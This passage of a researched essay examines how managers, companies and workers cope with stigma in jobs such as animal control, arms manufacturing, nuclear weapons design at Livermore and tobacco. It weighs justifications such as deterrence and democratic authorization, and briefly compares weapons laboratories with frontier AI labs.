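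Ten years later, *Congruence work in stigmatized occupations* (Ashforth, Kreiner and colleagues, 2017) turned from the managers' own difficulties to what they did for their staff. "Congruence work" means everything managers do or say to try to make employees feel they fit the job. A conference summary of this research, *Managing Tainted Work* (Ashforth, Kreiner and colleagues, 2015), again gives a sample of 54 managers in 18 occupations. The two papers probably use the same interviews, so the later one does not independently confirm the first.

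Managers begin shielding workers at hiring, when they look for applicants with an affinity for the work and try to overcome the aversion most people feel. They also give applicants a realistic stigma preview, showing them the worst of the job and how others see it before they accept. One manager of animal control officers made applicants watch a euthanasia from start to finish as part of the second interview. Before this rule, a new employee might turn up on Monday, see 25 dead dogs and realize they couldn't do the job.

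New recruits may hold a stereotype of the occupation, which managers try to remove through "targeted divestiture". They may also hold a stereotype of the clients. A new debt collector, for example, may despise debtors, and his manager may ask him to see the debt from the customer's side. This is the opposite of what the firefighters did on the way to the bus station, and it suggests that a manager can sometimes correct a work group's prejudices. Recruits also need help dealing with friends, relatives and strangers who disapprove of the job.

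Some managers immerse newcomers in the tasks themselves at once, while others prefer gradual desensitization, in which repeated exposure in small steps weakens the reaction. The manager of an abortion clinic described taking the gradual approach. On the first day, new employees toured the rooms while they were not in use and learned what happened in each. They then dealt with patients but kept abortion itself "at arm's length", and only later moved into areas where they had to face it. The clinic had a separate surgery room for patients at a later stage of pregnancy, and staff could not take newcomers there in the first two weeks. The manager used gallows humor to explain the rule, saying it was meant to keep the experience from turning into *The Little Shop of Horrors*.

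After employees have settled in, managers still try to protect them from the hazards of the job and make sure that someone appreciates them. The manager of a drag cabaret said that everyone in the business had a "drag Mom", an experienced performer who took newcomers into a "family" and guided them. Many of the performers had been cast out by their own families, so the group gave them much more than reassurance about their work. Managers also control the boundary between "frontstage" and "backstage", terms that Goffman borrowed from the theater for what an audience sees and what it does not. A funeral home, for example, might keep mourners away from the embalming room.

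### Does any of this help?

Interviews with managers show only what managers say they do, and the 2017 paper accordingly defines congruence work as behavior that managers "perceive as helping" people to adjust. To find out whether this behavior helps, researchers would have to follow employees, including those who quit, and compare workplaces that use a practice with similar ones that do not.

There is some evidence of this kind about realistic job previews. Ruiz Munoz cites a meta-analysis which found that they reduce turnover cheaply. She also describes a 2012 study of animal shelters, in which newcomers who had more sources of information about the job before they were hired were less likely to quit. These sources included a written job description, a visit to the shelter or an acquaintance who worked there. But someone with an acquaintance at the shelter may stay because of that person.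 A preview can also reduce turnover by deterring people who would have quit, without making the work easier for those who stay.

Ruiz Munoz studied a North Carolina slaughterhouse that she had managed. The plant introduced recruits to the work in stages, with three days in a classroom followed by two days split between the classroom and the processing floor, where they only watched. In the first week, 348 newcomers completed her survey, but only 113 did in the sixth. She describes turnover as high and says this is normal for a slaughterhouse. The plant had no comparison group without the program, so nobody can tell whether it reduced departures. The figures do show that a gradual start doesn't guarantee that people will get used to the job.

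Employees may also see their managers' efforts differently. In a study that Ruiz Munoz cites, researchers asked American animal shelter workers what would help them with the stress of euthanasia. The most common suggestion was more support from management.

### The same methods in good work and bad

These methods can work whether or not the job is worthwhile. A veterinary technician who has to help put down a dog that is in pain and cannot recover will do it better if she has seen the procedure before, trusts the people beside her and can joke with them afterwards. Suppose a company sells worthless investments by telephone. A new employee starts by updating contact lists, then listens to calls and eventually makes them. An older colleague looks after him, the team drinks together on Fridays, and everyone jokes about greedy customers. He may become as calm as the technician for the same reasons.

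Researchers in the field know about this problem. Tracy and Scott note that the way people justify their occupations can also help them rationalize fraud, and they cite a 2004 paper Ashforth co-wrote on corruption in organizations. Even the veterinary case isn't always simple. Ashforth and colleagues begin their 2017 paper by asking how a manager might introduce a novice to euthanizing healthy animals. Whether those deaths are necessary depends on facts such as how many homes and kennels are available, and the novice's peace of mind doesn't change those facts.

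A realistic preview is harder to abuse than gradual desensitization because it gives applicants a chance to refuse. The investment company could not offer most of its applicants an honest one. With gradual desensitization, a person may accept a task after a series of smaller ones that they would have refused on the first day. At the abortion clinic, new employees learned on their first day what happened in each room, so the slow introduction spared them a shock without hiding the nature of the work. A recruit at the investment company may not find out what he is selling until he has friends there and depends on the salary.

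Telling applicants honestly what the job involves is not a complete safeguard either, because it also drives away the people most likely to object later. A fraudster could tell the truth to applicants he expects not to care, but he could not safely let his staff talk freely with the customers who lost their savings. A shelter manager, by contrast, can safely go over the records with the staff and ask which animals they might have saved.

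## What happens when a whole company or industry is stigmatized?

An accountant at a cigarette company does much the same work as one at a furniture company, and few people think of accountancy as dirty work. If strangers disapprove of her job, it is because of her employer. How she can defend her job therefore depends partly on how the company responds to its critics.

Former employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal, may have suffered in this way. *Stigma: Removal beats coping strategies*, an article from Arizona State University's business school, reports that more than 4,000 of them lost their jobs and an estimated 30% were still unemployed nine months later. One former logistics manager suspected that employers saw Enron on a résumé and assumed the applicant was crooked. He may have been right, but the American job market was weak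 at the time, and the 30% figure is not compared with the rate for any other group.

### Core stigma and event stigma

Bryant Hudson (2008), in *Against All Odds*, distinguished two kinds of stigma. Event stigma follows a particular episode, such as the Enron scandal, and an organization can recover from it. Core stigma attaches to what an organization routinely does, such as selling cigarettes, and Hudson called it nonrecoverable.

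Suppose investigators catch an arms company paying bribes. The company can apologize, dismiss the managers responsible and let outside auditors check its contracts. If the bribery stops, the accusation gradually becomes a description of the company's past. None of these steps answers a critic who objects to the company selling missiles. It cannot sensibly apologize for selling them while planning to sell more, and it could satisfy the critic only by leaving the business.

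Companies with a core stigma still often last for decades. Hudson's explanation starts from the fact that outsiders disagree about companies, as they do about occupations. Hudson, Patterson and Dong (2025) make the same point in *Organizational Stigma*, an overview of the research. A casino can survive on the support of its customers and the city treasurer even if its neighbors want it closed.

Core stigma may not always be "nonrecoverable." *Let's Talk Stigma Out* (2026) examines cooperatives in the Italian region of Lazio after a corruption scandal at one of them. The scandal first brought event stigma, then exposed contradictions in what the cooperatives were supposed to be, which gave them a core stigma as well. They eventually removed the core stigma through their dealings with one another and with outsiders. But a cooperative can probably correct such contradictions and remain a cooperative,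 while a cigarette company can't remove the source of its stigma without giving up cigarettes.

Core stigma can also fade because the audience changes its mind. *Defense of Europe as a Responsible Investment* (Davis, 2025) reports that Western investors last debated arms shares vigorously around the time of the Vietnam War, when socially responsible investment bodies drew up guidelines against owning them. Concern about Europe's security has now reopened the debate. A missile engineer could therefore find that his employer has become respectable without changing what it does.

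### How stigma spreads to partners

Disapproval of an organization can spread to the people and companies that deal with it, which researchers call "stigma transfer." Hudson and Okhuysen (2009), in *Not with a Ten-Foot Pole*, studied this in men's bathhouses, where men go to meet other men for sex. They used observation, interviews and archives from places with different laws and attitudes. A bathhouse needs customers, suppliers and the cooperation of regulators, all of whom risk disapproval by dealing with it. Hudson and Okhuysen found that bathhouses survived by avoiding negative attention and shielding these partners. How they did this depended partly on how hostile their surroundings were.

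In a hostile town, a bathhouse could hide its connection to the laundry that washes its towels by keeping its door unmarked and asking the laundry to send a plain van. It could also segregate the laundry from the stigmatized part of the business by having the driver collect the towels from a separate building. In a more tolerant city, it could try to defuse the stigma by advertising openly and joining the local chamber of commerce, until a contract with it seemed ordinary.

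Employees are harder to shield from stigma than suppliers. A supplier may have many other customers, but most employees have one employer, and its name goes on their résumés. The problem may also extend to people who work for a stigmatized company's advisers. *I'm not Working for You!* (Durand, Mawdsley and Paolella, 2025) examines whether American corporate law firms with stigmatized clients find it harder to hire the best graduates, and whether good works or assurances about careers make up for it. Firms might also offer higher pay to attract these graduates.

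Stigma can spread between industries with no business connection, because critics compare them. *Discursive struggles and contested stigma extensions* cites descriptions of sugar as "the new tobacco" and of the fossil fuel industry's "tobacco moment". A chemist at a sugar company may have to answer an accusation that people first made against cigarette makers. Whether the accusation is fair depends on how sugar affects people's health and what the company knew about those effects.

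### Arms makers that also make other things

Some arms companies make little except weapons, while others also build airliners or satellites. In *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations*, Vergne (2012) used this variety to find out why some arms companies attract more disapproval than others. He studied the global industry from 1996 to 2007 using qualitative and quantitative methods.

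Vergne found that companies in a stigmatized industry did not automatically face disapproval. Those that also belonged to other categories faced less of it, because the other categories drew attention away from the stigma. According to Vergne, managers can change these associations by entering other industries or changing which customers they sell to. The effect depended on which categories had people's attention, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 shifted that attention.

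Diversification made hostile opinions less hostile, but it also made favorable ones less favorable. A company that sells both fighters and airliners may face less criticism for the fighters but also get less credit for the airliners.

These studies measure disapproval by the press criticism a company receives for activities specific to the arms trade. A later study, *How Common Owners Contain the Costs of Media Disapproval in Controversial Industries* (DesJardine, Sadri Karami and Samei, 2025), describes the procedure in detail. DesJardine and colleagues searched 68 general and 25 defense publications for articles about arms manufacturers that contained both a hostile word, such as "condemn" or "unethical", and a word connected with arms. They read all 4,386 results and kept those whose criticism matched one of six negative stereotypes of the industry, such as war profiteering. Complaints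 about pollution or low pay did not count. This left 2,827 articles. When a second person recoded a tenth of the sample, the two sets of codes agreed 93% of the time.

The method separates criticism of weapons from general bad press quite well, but it does not measure what the public thinks. A little-known maker of bomb casings might have an almost clean record because no journalist has heard of it.

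Durand and Vergne (2015), in *Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries*, found that media attacks made arms companies more likely to sell some of their arms business. A food company might answer bad publicity with a campaign of its own. An arms company that did so would remind people that it makes arms, and companies in stigmatized industries try to avoid such reminders. Durand and Vergne argued that an arms company can respond by selling some of its arms business instead.

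Press attacks on a rival had the same effect as attacks on the company itself, but it was weaker, especially when the rival was in a different part of the arms industry. A rifle maker, for instance, would react more to criticism of another rifle maker than to criticism of a submarine builder. Selling a factory reduces the seller's connection with the industry, but the workers may go on making the same rifles for a buyer who is less concerned about press criticism.

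Companies have financial reasons to react to stigma. *The disparate economic outcomes of stigma* (Sadri, Piazza and colleagues, 2023) compared public condemnation of arms producers between 1998 and 2016 with their share prices. It found that criticism could reduce returns, especially when the critics had authority on the subject: nonprofits and the media on harmful behavior, politicians on illegal behavior, and investors on unethical affiliations.

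### Six kinds of response

Companies deal with stigma in at least six ways, and many use several at once. The studies behind the list measured things like press coverage, asset sales and share prices, so the last column is an inference about employees, based on the tactics that workers in other stigmatized jobs use.

| Response | What the company does | What an employee may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Keeps the business or its partners out of view | Fewer awkward questions |
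| Diversification | Enters respectable industries or sells tainted assets | Something harmless to talk about |
| Renaming | Drops words or names that people associate with the stigma | An employer's name that strangers don't react to |
| Philanthropy | Gives money to good causes | A reason for pride that has nothing to do with the product |
| Self-regulation | Sets limits on how it makes or sells the product | Grounds for saying that the company behaves responsibly |
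| Open defiance | Defends the business and attacks its critics | Ready-made arguments and a common opponent |

Most of these responses make it easier for workers to use tactics they might have used anyway. Diversification and philanthropy give them something to refocus on. Self-regulation helps them recalibrate by letting them compare their employer with a less careful one, and defiance encourages them to discount critics. Concealment, by contrast, may spare employees some unpleasant conversations, but a company that avoids the subject in public gives them little to say when it does come up.

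A company can easily change its name without changing its product, as the cigarette maker Philip Morris Companies did when it became Altria in 2003. American tattooists went beyond renaming and tried to regulate themselves, but the attempt failed. Ashforth and Kreiner cite that failure as one reason states introduced minimum standards and training. Employees who trust their industry's code of conduct therefore have good reason to ask who enforces it.

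Self-regulation that works can alarm the rest of the industry. In 2000, the gunmaker Smith & Wesson gave in to pressure and agreed to stricter safety measures for the sale and use of its handguns. President Clinton hoped that other gunmakers would follow, but DesJardine and colleagues recount that Smith & Wesson's rivals feared the agreement would lead to more regulation for all gunmakers.

They argue that investors who own shares in several arms companies have the same worry. If one company gives up a disputed practice, it implicitly admits that the practice is wrong, which puts pressure on the others to give it up too. Such investors should therefore want a stake in any company that might give in. Among 151 arms manufacturers, each additional critical article about a company was associated with a 0.026% rise in the stake that each rival's investors held in that company, or about $2.55 million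 for a company of average value. Nearly all of the increase came from index investors, who cannot easily leave an industry, and most of it followed criticism by politicians. Companies whose rivals' investors bought shares in them then distanced themselves less from the arms business.

The pattern fits the argument, but other explanations are possible. Index funds buy and sell for mechanical reasons, and the study has no record of what investors said to managers. It also measures distancing only by what companies bought and sold over the next two years, so a safety agreement like Smith & Wesson's would not count. If the argument is right, philanthropy has an advantage over reform. DesJardine and colleagues note that socially responsible projects can improve the reputation of a company's rivals, while abandoning a disputed practice makes those rivals look worse. An employee may then learn very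 little from a generous donations program about whether the company is willing to change its product.

Some companies respond to stigma by withdrawing from the industry. *Categorical Stigma and Firm Disengagement*, a study of American nuclear power generation from 1970 to 2000, treats withdrawal as an alternative to managing impressions. It may be the most convincing response to critics but the worst one for employees. A reactor operator who had spent years defending nuclear power to his neighbors would find that his own employer no longer wanted to be in the business.

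### Can hostility make a company stronger?

Thomas Roulet, an organization theorist, worked on the London trading floor of the bank BNP Paribas during the financial crisis. He found it hard to explain his job at dinner parties and wondered how his colleagues could still be proud of their employers. Roulet argues in *The Power of Being Divisive* (2020) that disapproval has helped some of the most hated companies build a stronger culture and attract the right employees and customers. Groups under attack can form a positive identity around a common enemy, much as Ashforth and Kreiner expect of stigmatized occupations.

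Criticism could make a workforce more loyal overall by making existing employees more loyal, or by driving out doubters and putting off applicants who share their doubts. The second process would not require any individual to change.

Roulet's best-known evidence comes from *Sins for some, virtues for others*, which studied how often client companies invited investment banks to help run initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Beneficial wrongdoing* (2018), the study covered 28 banks, 5,147 invitations and about 70,000 articles in three American newspapers from 2007 to 2011. Roulet scored the articles using a list of 204 words that suggested greed, violence, secrecy or recklessness, such as "shameless" and "casino".

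Banks that the newspapers linked more closely to these words received more invitations, even after he controlled for their size, lines of business and past performance. He concluded that corporate clients shared the bankers' values and took the criticism as a sign that a bank was good at its job. Alternatively, the most aggressive banks may have attracted both critics and clients, without the criticism itself winning any business.

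Either way, a bank can win clients while its staff become demoralized. Roulet said that some graduates were turning away from investment banking toward technology companies and start-ups, and that many banks had begun to rethink their identity. His book also discusses the video game company Electronic Arts, whose sales and share price rose while players complained furiously about its games. This example shows that a company can prosper despite hostility, but not that the hostility helped.

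Further evidence suggests that organizations can survive stigma, even when it concerns harm. *Eliciting Acceptance for 'Illicit' Organizations* studied mixed martial arts organizations, which critics attacked for how the sport looked, its lawlessness and the harm it did. The sport gained acceptance anyway, and according to the study, stigma can contribute to that acceptance. Fighters and promoters presumably found their work easier to explain afterwards.

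### Do employees follow the company's line?

Stigma can divide employees instead of uniting them against outsiders. In *Defiance and Sympathy*, Noh and Yu (2024) studied a South Korean public broadcaster that people first stigmatized for its association with an authoritarian government. Some staff defied the critics and wanted to stay close to the government. Others shared the critics' values, and the two groups competed for control of the journalism. Outside criticism probably helped the second group more than it threatened them.

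Workers may deal with a stigma in their own way even where there is no open conflict. *Stigma Management within and between Levels* (2026) draws on 61 interviews with people in the Australian coal industry to compare how the industry, its companies and individual workers respond to the same stigma. Each level influenced the others, but their strategies overlapped only in part and differed substantially, so a coal company's advertisements are a poor guide to how its miners explain their work to their families.

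The kind of stigma probably matters too. Frandsen and Morsing (2022), in *Behind the Stigma Shield*, studied how frontline employees of Danske Bank coped, at work and at home, after its money-laundering scandal. A cashier there could truthfully say she had taken no part in it and hoped the bank would stop. The accountant at the cigarette company can say she has never sold a cigarette, but she can't reasonably hope that the company stops selling them and expect to keep her job.

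## How do people who build weapons justify their work?

Jensen and Sandström interviewed people in a similar position to the cigarette company's accountant. Five worked for a large Swedish arms company, as an IT administrator, an assembler, a marketing manager and two communications staff. The other five worked for two small pornography companies, mostly in bookkeeping and sales support. The researchers interviewed each person twice, three to six months apart, because they suspected people who deal with disapproval out of habit may never have put into words how they do it.

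Most of the disapproval came from people outside work. One communicator's friends called her "the gun dealer", and she avoided discussing her job with them because she thought it could end the friendship. When strangers asked where she worked, she gave the parent company's acronym, and the conversation moved on because they did not like to admit they had never heard of it. The IT administrator told his children they didn't have to mention his employer, since he could argue about it more easily than they could. In a Swedish article on the same interviews, Sandström quotes an arms employee who had seen people turn their backs when they learned where the employee worked.

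Hardly anyone inside the company raised the subject. The other communicator could not remember any conversation about it in all his years there. When the researchers asked the assembler whether his union had taken it up, he replied that at least the union let him be a member.

Ashforth and Kreiner's model predicts that people under this kind of threat will draw together. Jensen and Sandström think the model doesn't account for these workers because earlier researchers mostly chose occupations that are stigmatized in themselves, such as exotic dancing, and studied them in the workplace. An IT administrator at a weapons company has a respectable occupation and may feel no kinship with a ballistics engineer. Jensen and Sandström call such workers a "series", a term they take from Jean-Paul Sartre and the political theorist Iris Marion Young. People waiting for the same bus are a series because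 they share a situation without forming a group.

Ten people are too few to show how common this is. The workers were also less alone than the term suggests. The first communicator said she found it easier to explain her job once she understood that the company defended people and obeyed the law. Nobody had taught her this, but she had picked it up from how colleagues talked. Jensen and Sandström also describe work as a place where these people could relax, which is much of what a social buffer provides.

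The "necessity shield" does not seem to explain why the arms workers failed to band together, because the pornography workers, who could not appeal to national defense, did not band together either.

### The bomb designers of Livermore

Jensen and Sandström deliberately left out the people who control an arms company's core technology. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied such people at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Gusterson had campaigned against the arms race. He told Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, that he once debated a Livermore designer at a high school and was shocked to find that he liked him.

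Gusterson moved to Livermore in 1987, shared houses with laboratory employees, went to their churches and joined their sports teams. He had no security clearance, so he could visit only the laboratory's cafeteria. Yee (1998) points out in *Nuclear Rites*, a review of Gusterson's book, that the book therefore rests on interviews rather than on watching people work.

In *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, a recorded talk, Gusterson says that more of the scientists were liberal than conservative, though he had expected to find right-wing Republicans, and that some had protested against the Vietnam War. About 70% were active Christians, mostly in mainline denominations, and he also met Jews, Mormons and a couple of Buddhists. He told the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott in 2008 that a few evangelicals troubled him because they thought their weapons were part of God's plan to end the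 world in fire.

One designer, whom he called Sylvia, was a Japanese-American woman whose aunt had witnessed the bombing of Hiroshima and suffered radiation sickness. A teaching case from McMaster University quotes her as saying she joined partly because she feared big weapons and wanted to see for herself what was going on. She thought of her work as protecting children.

Views apparently varied less among senior managers. In *At Peace With The Bomb*, DeWitt wrote in 1989 that many of them were fairly hawkish and that people who did not share their views did not rise to high positions. As a Livermore physicist, DeWitt knew the laboratory well, but he was hardly neutral, having criticized it in public for years to the detriment of his career.

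Most of the scientists believed in deterrence. They thought nuclear weapons kept the peace by making war too dangerous, and that nobody would ever use them. One scientist who had protested the Vietnam War had left graduate school when jobs for physicists were scarce. He reasoned that any conventional weapons he designed would kill people, whereas nuclear weapons would save lives. Another scientist told Gusterson he was proud of saving millions of lives by preventing a third world war.

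Few of the weapons scientists gave deterrence as their reason for taking the job. They talked about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork and the equipment. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* adds that many wanted to escape the grant proposals and tenure battles of universities. They may have adopted deterrence afterwards to defend a choice they had made for other reasons. But even someone drawn by the supercomputers might have refused the job if he had thought the weapons made war more likely.

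### Clearance, apprenticeship and the test

New scientists entered the work in stages, starting with the security clearance investigation, which Gusterson treats as a rite of passage. Secrecy set them apart as a privileged and rather isolated elite, made them loyal to one another and taught them to watch their own behavior, according to a passage from his book in *Working with Secrets*, a collection of excerpts by LASG, a group critical of the laboratories. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) reports that one wife learned what her husband was working on only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson.

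Secrecy also made it harder to leave. The political scientist Debra Rosenthal interviewed staff at the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories in New Mexico and found that they could not list classified projects on a public résumé, so the longer they stayed, the less they had to show another employer.

Newcomers then worked as apprentices to experienced designers until they got a nuclear test of their own. Designers competed for places on the test schedule, and those who got one might work 70 or 80 hours a week as the date approached. By the late 1980s, Gusterson told Caldicott, the United States was running about 18 tests a year, at up to $50 million each. The designers watched needles flicker in a control room during a test. Within hours a crater usually opened in the Nevada desert, and some designers still liked to visit their craters years later.

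Gusterson thinks the tests reassured designers about deterrence as well as checking the physics. When an explosion was as large as a designer had predicted, he felt that he controlled the bomb. In Gusterson's account, this sense of mastery spread to the political system around the weapons, so that each test became a "symbolic simulation" of deterrence. He places part of this process in the unconscious, where it is hard to check, and he also told Dreifus that scientists just like doing experiments. If the designers did take successful tests as evidence that deterrence would work, they were mistaken, because understanding the bomb didn't tell them how a frightened president would behave in a crisis.

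The work also distanced the scientists from the victims. MIT Technology Review reports that most of the scientists mentioned the human effects of their bombs only in passing. The book compares three who had seen explosions above ground. The first found the sight interesting and spectacular. The second felt a heaviness that left him with lasting misgivings. The third crouched in terror, wet himself and eventually stopped working on weapons. Later designers saw only the needles and never had an experience like these that might have changed their minds.

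When Gusterson asked about ethics, many scientists each told him he was lucky to have found the one person who thought about it, because their colleagues did not. They were evidently wrong about one another. Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement, also assumed that most employees had never thought much about the morality of the work, according to a passage of the book that LASG reproduces. Gusterson blames the laboratory for providing no place to discuss it.

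*Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research* (Brown, 1989) gives a different picture. Paul Brown, a Livermore scientist defending the work at a conference, said that he and his colleagues constantly debated its morality. He described seven meetings on nuclear ethics, which began when some Catholic scientists approached the local bishop. Almost 100 people, including some from outside the laboratory, came to the latest one, but the laboratory had more than 8,000 employees, so both accounts could be accurate.

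Gusterson himself arrived with nightmares about nuclear war, but over time he came to share the scientists' ease with the bomb and the nightmares stopped. He had no clearance or weapons career to protect, so spending time with the scientists might have been enough to change him. However, the Cold War ended during the same years, which must have eased the fears of many people who had never met a weapons designer and may have eased his too.

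Livermore is probably the closest historical comparison for frontier AI labs. Its scientists were an elite with excellent equipment, and many were politically liberal. They knew their weapons could kill millions of people, but they thought building them made the world safer. Most also trusted Western countries with the technology and thought it would be wrong to build it for countries such as Iran or North Korea. One large difference is that the designers had a single customer, the government, and hoped it would never use the weapons, while AI companies sell to the public and want people to use their models every day.

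### Six justifications

People who build weapons and their defenders use at least six justifications. The table gives a typical version of each and the tactic it most resembles.

| Justification | Typical version | Main tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Defense and deterrence | "Our weapons prevent wars." | Reframing: infusing value |
| Democratic authorization | "Voters and Congress asked for this." | Reframing: denying responsibility |
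| The user's responsibility | "It depends on what the customer does with it." | Reframing: denying responsibility |
| Precision | "Guided weapons kill fewer bystanders than the old ones did." | Recalibrating |
| Jobs | "The industry employs people and develops new technology." | Refocusing |
| Replaceability | "Someone has to do it, so it might as well be me." | Reframing: denying responsibility |

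The Swedish assembler placed responsibility on the user. The company's marketing manager did too, but he also appealed to authorization, since he regarded the government's export rules as a guarantee that the company did nothing wrong, morally or legally. A Los Alamos engineer, whom Rosenthal quotes in LASG's *Personal Ambivalence*, argued from replaceability, though she called her reasoning "probably a cop-out". She said that the Russians and Chinese were going "full tilt" and that, since the work had to be done, she might as well make sure someone did it right.

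Claims that a weapon is precise depend on who counts the casualties. The editors who published Caldicott's interview in the magazine *Guernica* objected to official praise for the accuracy of American drone strikes. They pointed out that the government counted every man of military age near a strike as a combatant. Under that rule, a strike could kill several male bystanders and still be recorded as perfectly precise.

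Some workers avoided the need for a justification by doubting that they made weapons. Rosenthal asked three members of a small group at Sandia, who all worked on the same shock-wave experiments, how much of their work concerned nuclear weapons. The technician said three-quarters, and a young scientist with a new doctorate said about 5%. The oldest refused to label the work and called it all basic research. But a maintenance supervisor at Los Alamos who had never seen a bomb part called himself a weapons worker, because the laboratory could not run without him.

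Others compared their weapons with other kinds. According to Publishers Weekly's review of Rosenthal's *At the Heart of the Bomb*, one scientist in the book likened the neutron bomb to a rifle. This comparison recalibrates the bomb by making it seem ordinary. The designers who thought nuclear weapons were more ethical than napalm were using social weighting.

### Is deterrence a good argument?

Deterrence is the strongest of the six justifications, because if it works, building these weapons has saved an enormous number of lives. Brown argued that each year without a major war between the superpowers added to the evidence, and that the policy had worked for 43 years. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a dangerous policy could also have produced it with moderate luck. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, there would still have been about a 65% chance of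 getting through 43 years without one. At that rate, a nuclear war would be more likely than not within a century.

The designers' certainty that nobody would use the weapons is also hard to reconcile with deterrence theory. Brown quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye, who argued that weapons deter nobody if there is no chance that anyone will use them. A designer who believes in deterrence therefore has to accept some risk that his warhead will explode over a city, though he can argue that the risk is worth taking.

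Even a successful deterrent would not justify every new warhead. Brown distinguished "minimum deterrence", which needs only enough weapons to inflict overwhelming harm in return, from the "dynamic" kind he favored, which requires constant modernization. Robert McNamara, a former defense secretary, thought deterrence required at most 500 weapons. If he was right, it could have kept the peace without much of Livermore's work.

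The argument would be sound if three things were true. First, fear of nuclear retaliation must have stopped leaders from starting wars, and historians can look for evidence of this in government archives. Second, the lives saved must outweigh the risk of nuclear war, including accidental war. Third, the particular design must have made the deterrent safer or more credible than existing weapons did. An individual designer is best placed to judge the third.

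The physicist Joseph Rotblat did check his reasons against the facts. He joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because he feared that Germany would build one first. Scientific American's *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists’ Moral and Ethical Responsibities* recounts that he left before the project was finished, once he realized its true purpose. His colleagues completed the bomb without him, which is consistent with the replaceability argument, but his case is little evidence of what would have happened if fifty of them had left too.

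### Did the public authorize it?

Brown's other main defense was that the country had asked for the work. Voters had elected governments that promised a strong defense, and Congress instructed the laboratories every year to explore new nuclear technology, while the protesters at the gates were a small and shrinking minority. He conceded that this was "more of a populist than an ethical justification".

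He was probably right about public opinion. Weiner (2023) writes in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* that Americans tended to embrace nuclear threats during the Cold War while finding the weapons distasteful or even repugnant. This resembles the unspoken mandate that Hughes described.

A mandate is a weaker justification if those who receive it have shaped it. The laboratories advised the government on what it needed, and their budgets depended on the answer. Brown gave good evidence that this advice could be honest. Livermore analysts found faults in every proposed way of basing the MX missile while their colleagues were designing its warhead. They also concluded that Soviet nuclear tests were consistent with a treaty limit, although the Reagan administration said the Soviets had probably broken it.

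But Brown also described the case of Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons design program. Woodruff objected to overly optimistic reports that two other scientists, Edward Teller and Lowell Wood, had given policymakers about an X-ray laser. He wanted to write to the same policymakers, but managers preferred that he brief them in person, and he resigned his position. DeWitt accused the laboratories of going to Washington to "sell" new weapons and of lobbying against limits on testing, sometimes illegally.

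The dispute over nuclear testing is the best case for judging the weapons laboratories' advice. In the 1980s the laboratories insisted that they could not be sure old warheads would work unless they exploded some. Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer, told Congress that they could be sure without testing. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, an essay by Gusterson, calls him the laboratory's one public dissenter. Testing stopped in 1992, and the following year one of the laboratory directors said they could keep the weapons reliable if their funding stayed the same. Within a decade the laboratories had reversed their position. The new program spent billions of dollars on lasers and supercomputers that had not existed in the 1980s, so the earlier advice may have been sincere. But it turned out to be wrong about what was possible, and it favored the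 people who gave it.

Authorization would be a good argument if lawmakers had accurate advice from people with no stake in the decision and could realistically have refused. Even then, lawmakers could give permission only on behalf of the people they represented, and most of the people a nuclear war would kill live in other countries and never had a vote. The designers could also be selective about which of their government's promises they acknowledged. When one of them insisted to Gusterson that the United States had no treaty commitment to end the arms race, Gusterson mailed him a copy of the treaty that contained one, which the United States had ratified in 1970.

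### When events change the argument

In 1989, Livermore seemed about to lose the enemy that deterrence depends on. DeWitt wrote that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was weakening the case for the laboratories with every arms-control proposal, and that people might come to see them as dinosaurs. The Soviet Union collapsed two years later. Yet Gusterson says in his talk that the laboratories still have roughly as many weapons scientists as they had during the Cold War, and that the United States spends more on nuclear weapons research than its Cold War average. In 2024, Los Alamos published statements by its staff under the title *Voices of deterrence*. The argument may still hold, since Russia kept its arsenal and other countries built their own, but it has long outlasted the opponent it began with.

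Companies that make conventional weapons have had the opposite experience since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That April, the Swedish bank SEB let some of its funds buy defense shares again, about a year after barring them from doing so. In March 2025, the European Commission proposed a plan to mobilize up to €800 billion for defense, and that June, NATO's members agreed on a goal of spending 5% of their economic output on defense and related security by 2035. Fears about security after the invasion also reopened the investor debate that Davis describes.

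Investment and recruitment are imperfect measures of moral approval. An investor may buy arms shares because governments are ordering more weapons, yet dislike the industry as much as ever. Recruits may join a growing arms company because it offers more jobs and often better pay. Researchers could learn more by returning to the Swedish arms company and asking whether the communicator's friends still call her the gun dealer.

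Even if they have stopped, a ceasefire or a scandal over exports could bring the name back, much as the attacks of September 11, 2001 shifted attention in Vergne's data. Besides changing the mood, the invasion provided a clear case of a country that needed weapons to defend itself, which is evidence for the defense argument. It does much less to justify the industry's other sales. The Swedish company's senior communicator said that critics mostly questioned its exports to people who "do not have food on the table", and sending missiles to Ukraine doesn't address that criticism.

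## What did tobacco companies tell their own employees?

Gusterson had no security clearance, so his account of Livermore depends on what its scientists chose to tell him. Researchers who study the American tobacco industry can read its internal records, because lawsuits had forced cigarette companies to release more than 14 million documents by 2015. The University of California, San Francisco keeps these in a searchable public archive. They include memos, speeches, staff surveys and meeting notes, so researchers can compare what managers knew with what they told the public and their own employees.

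The archive began when a man named Williams, who had signed a confidentiality agreement, secretly copied several thousand pages of memos from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, according to the New York Review of Books. He sent copies to Stanton Glantz, an anti-tobacco activist at the university, who eventually gave them to its library. Brown & Williamson sued to suppress the memos and lost, and the library put them online. Later lawsuits released many more documents. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris documents, reports that in the largest settlement, in 1998, Philip Morris and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years.

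### What managers knew and what staff read

Some people in the industry understood the dangers early. In November 1961, Helmut Wakeham, a senior Philip Morris scientist, reported that nearly every class of compound in cigarette smoke contained carcinogens. In July 1963, Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote that his company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug".

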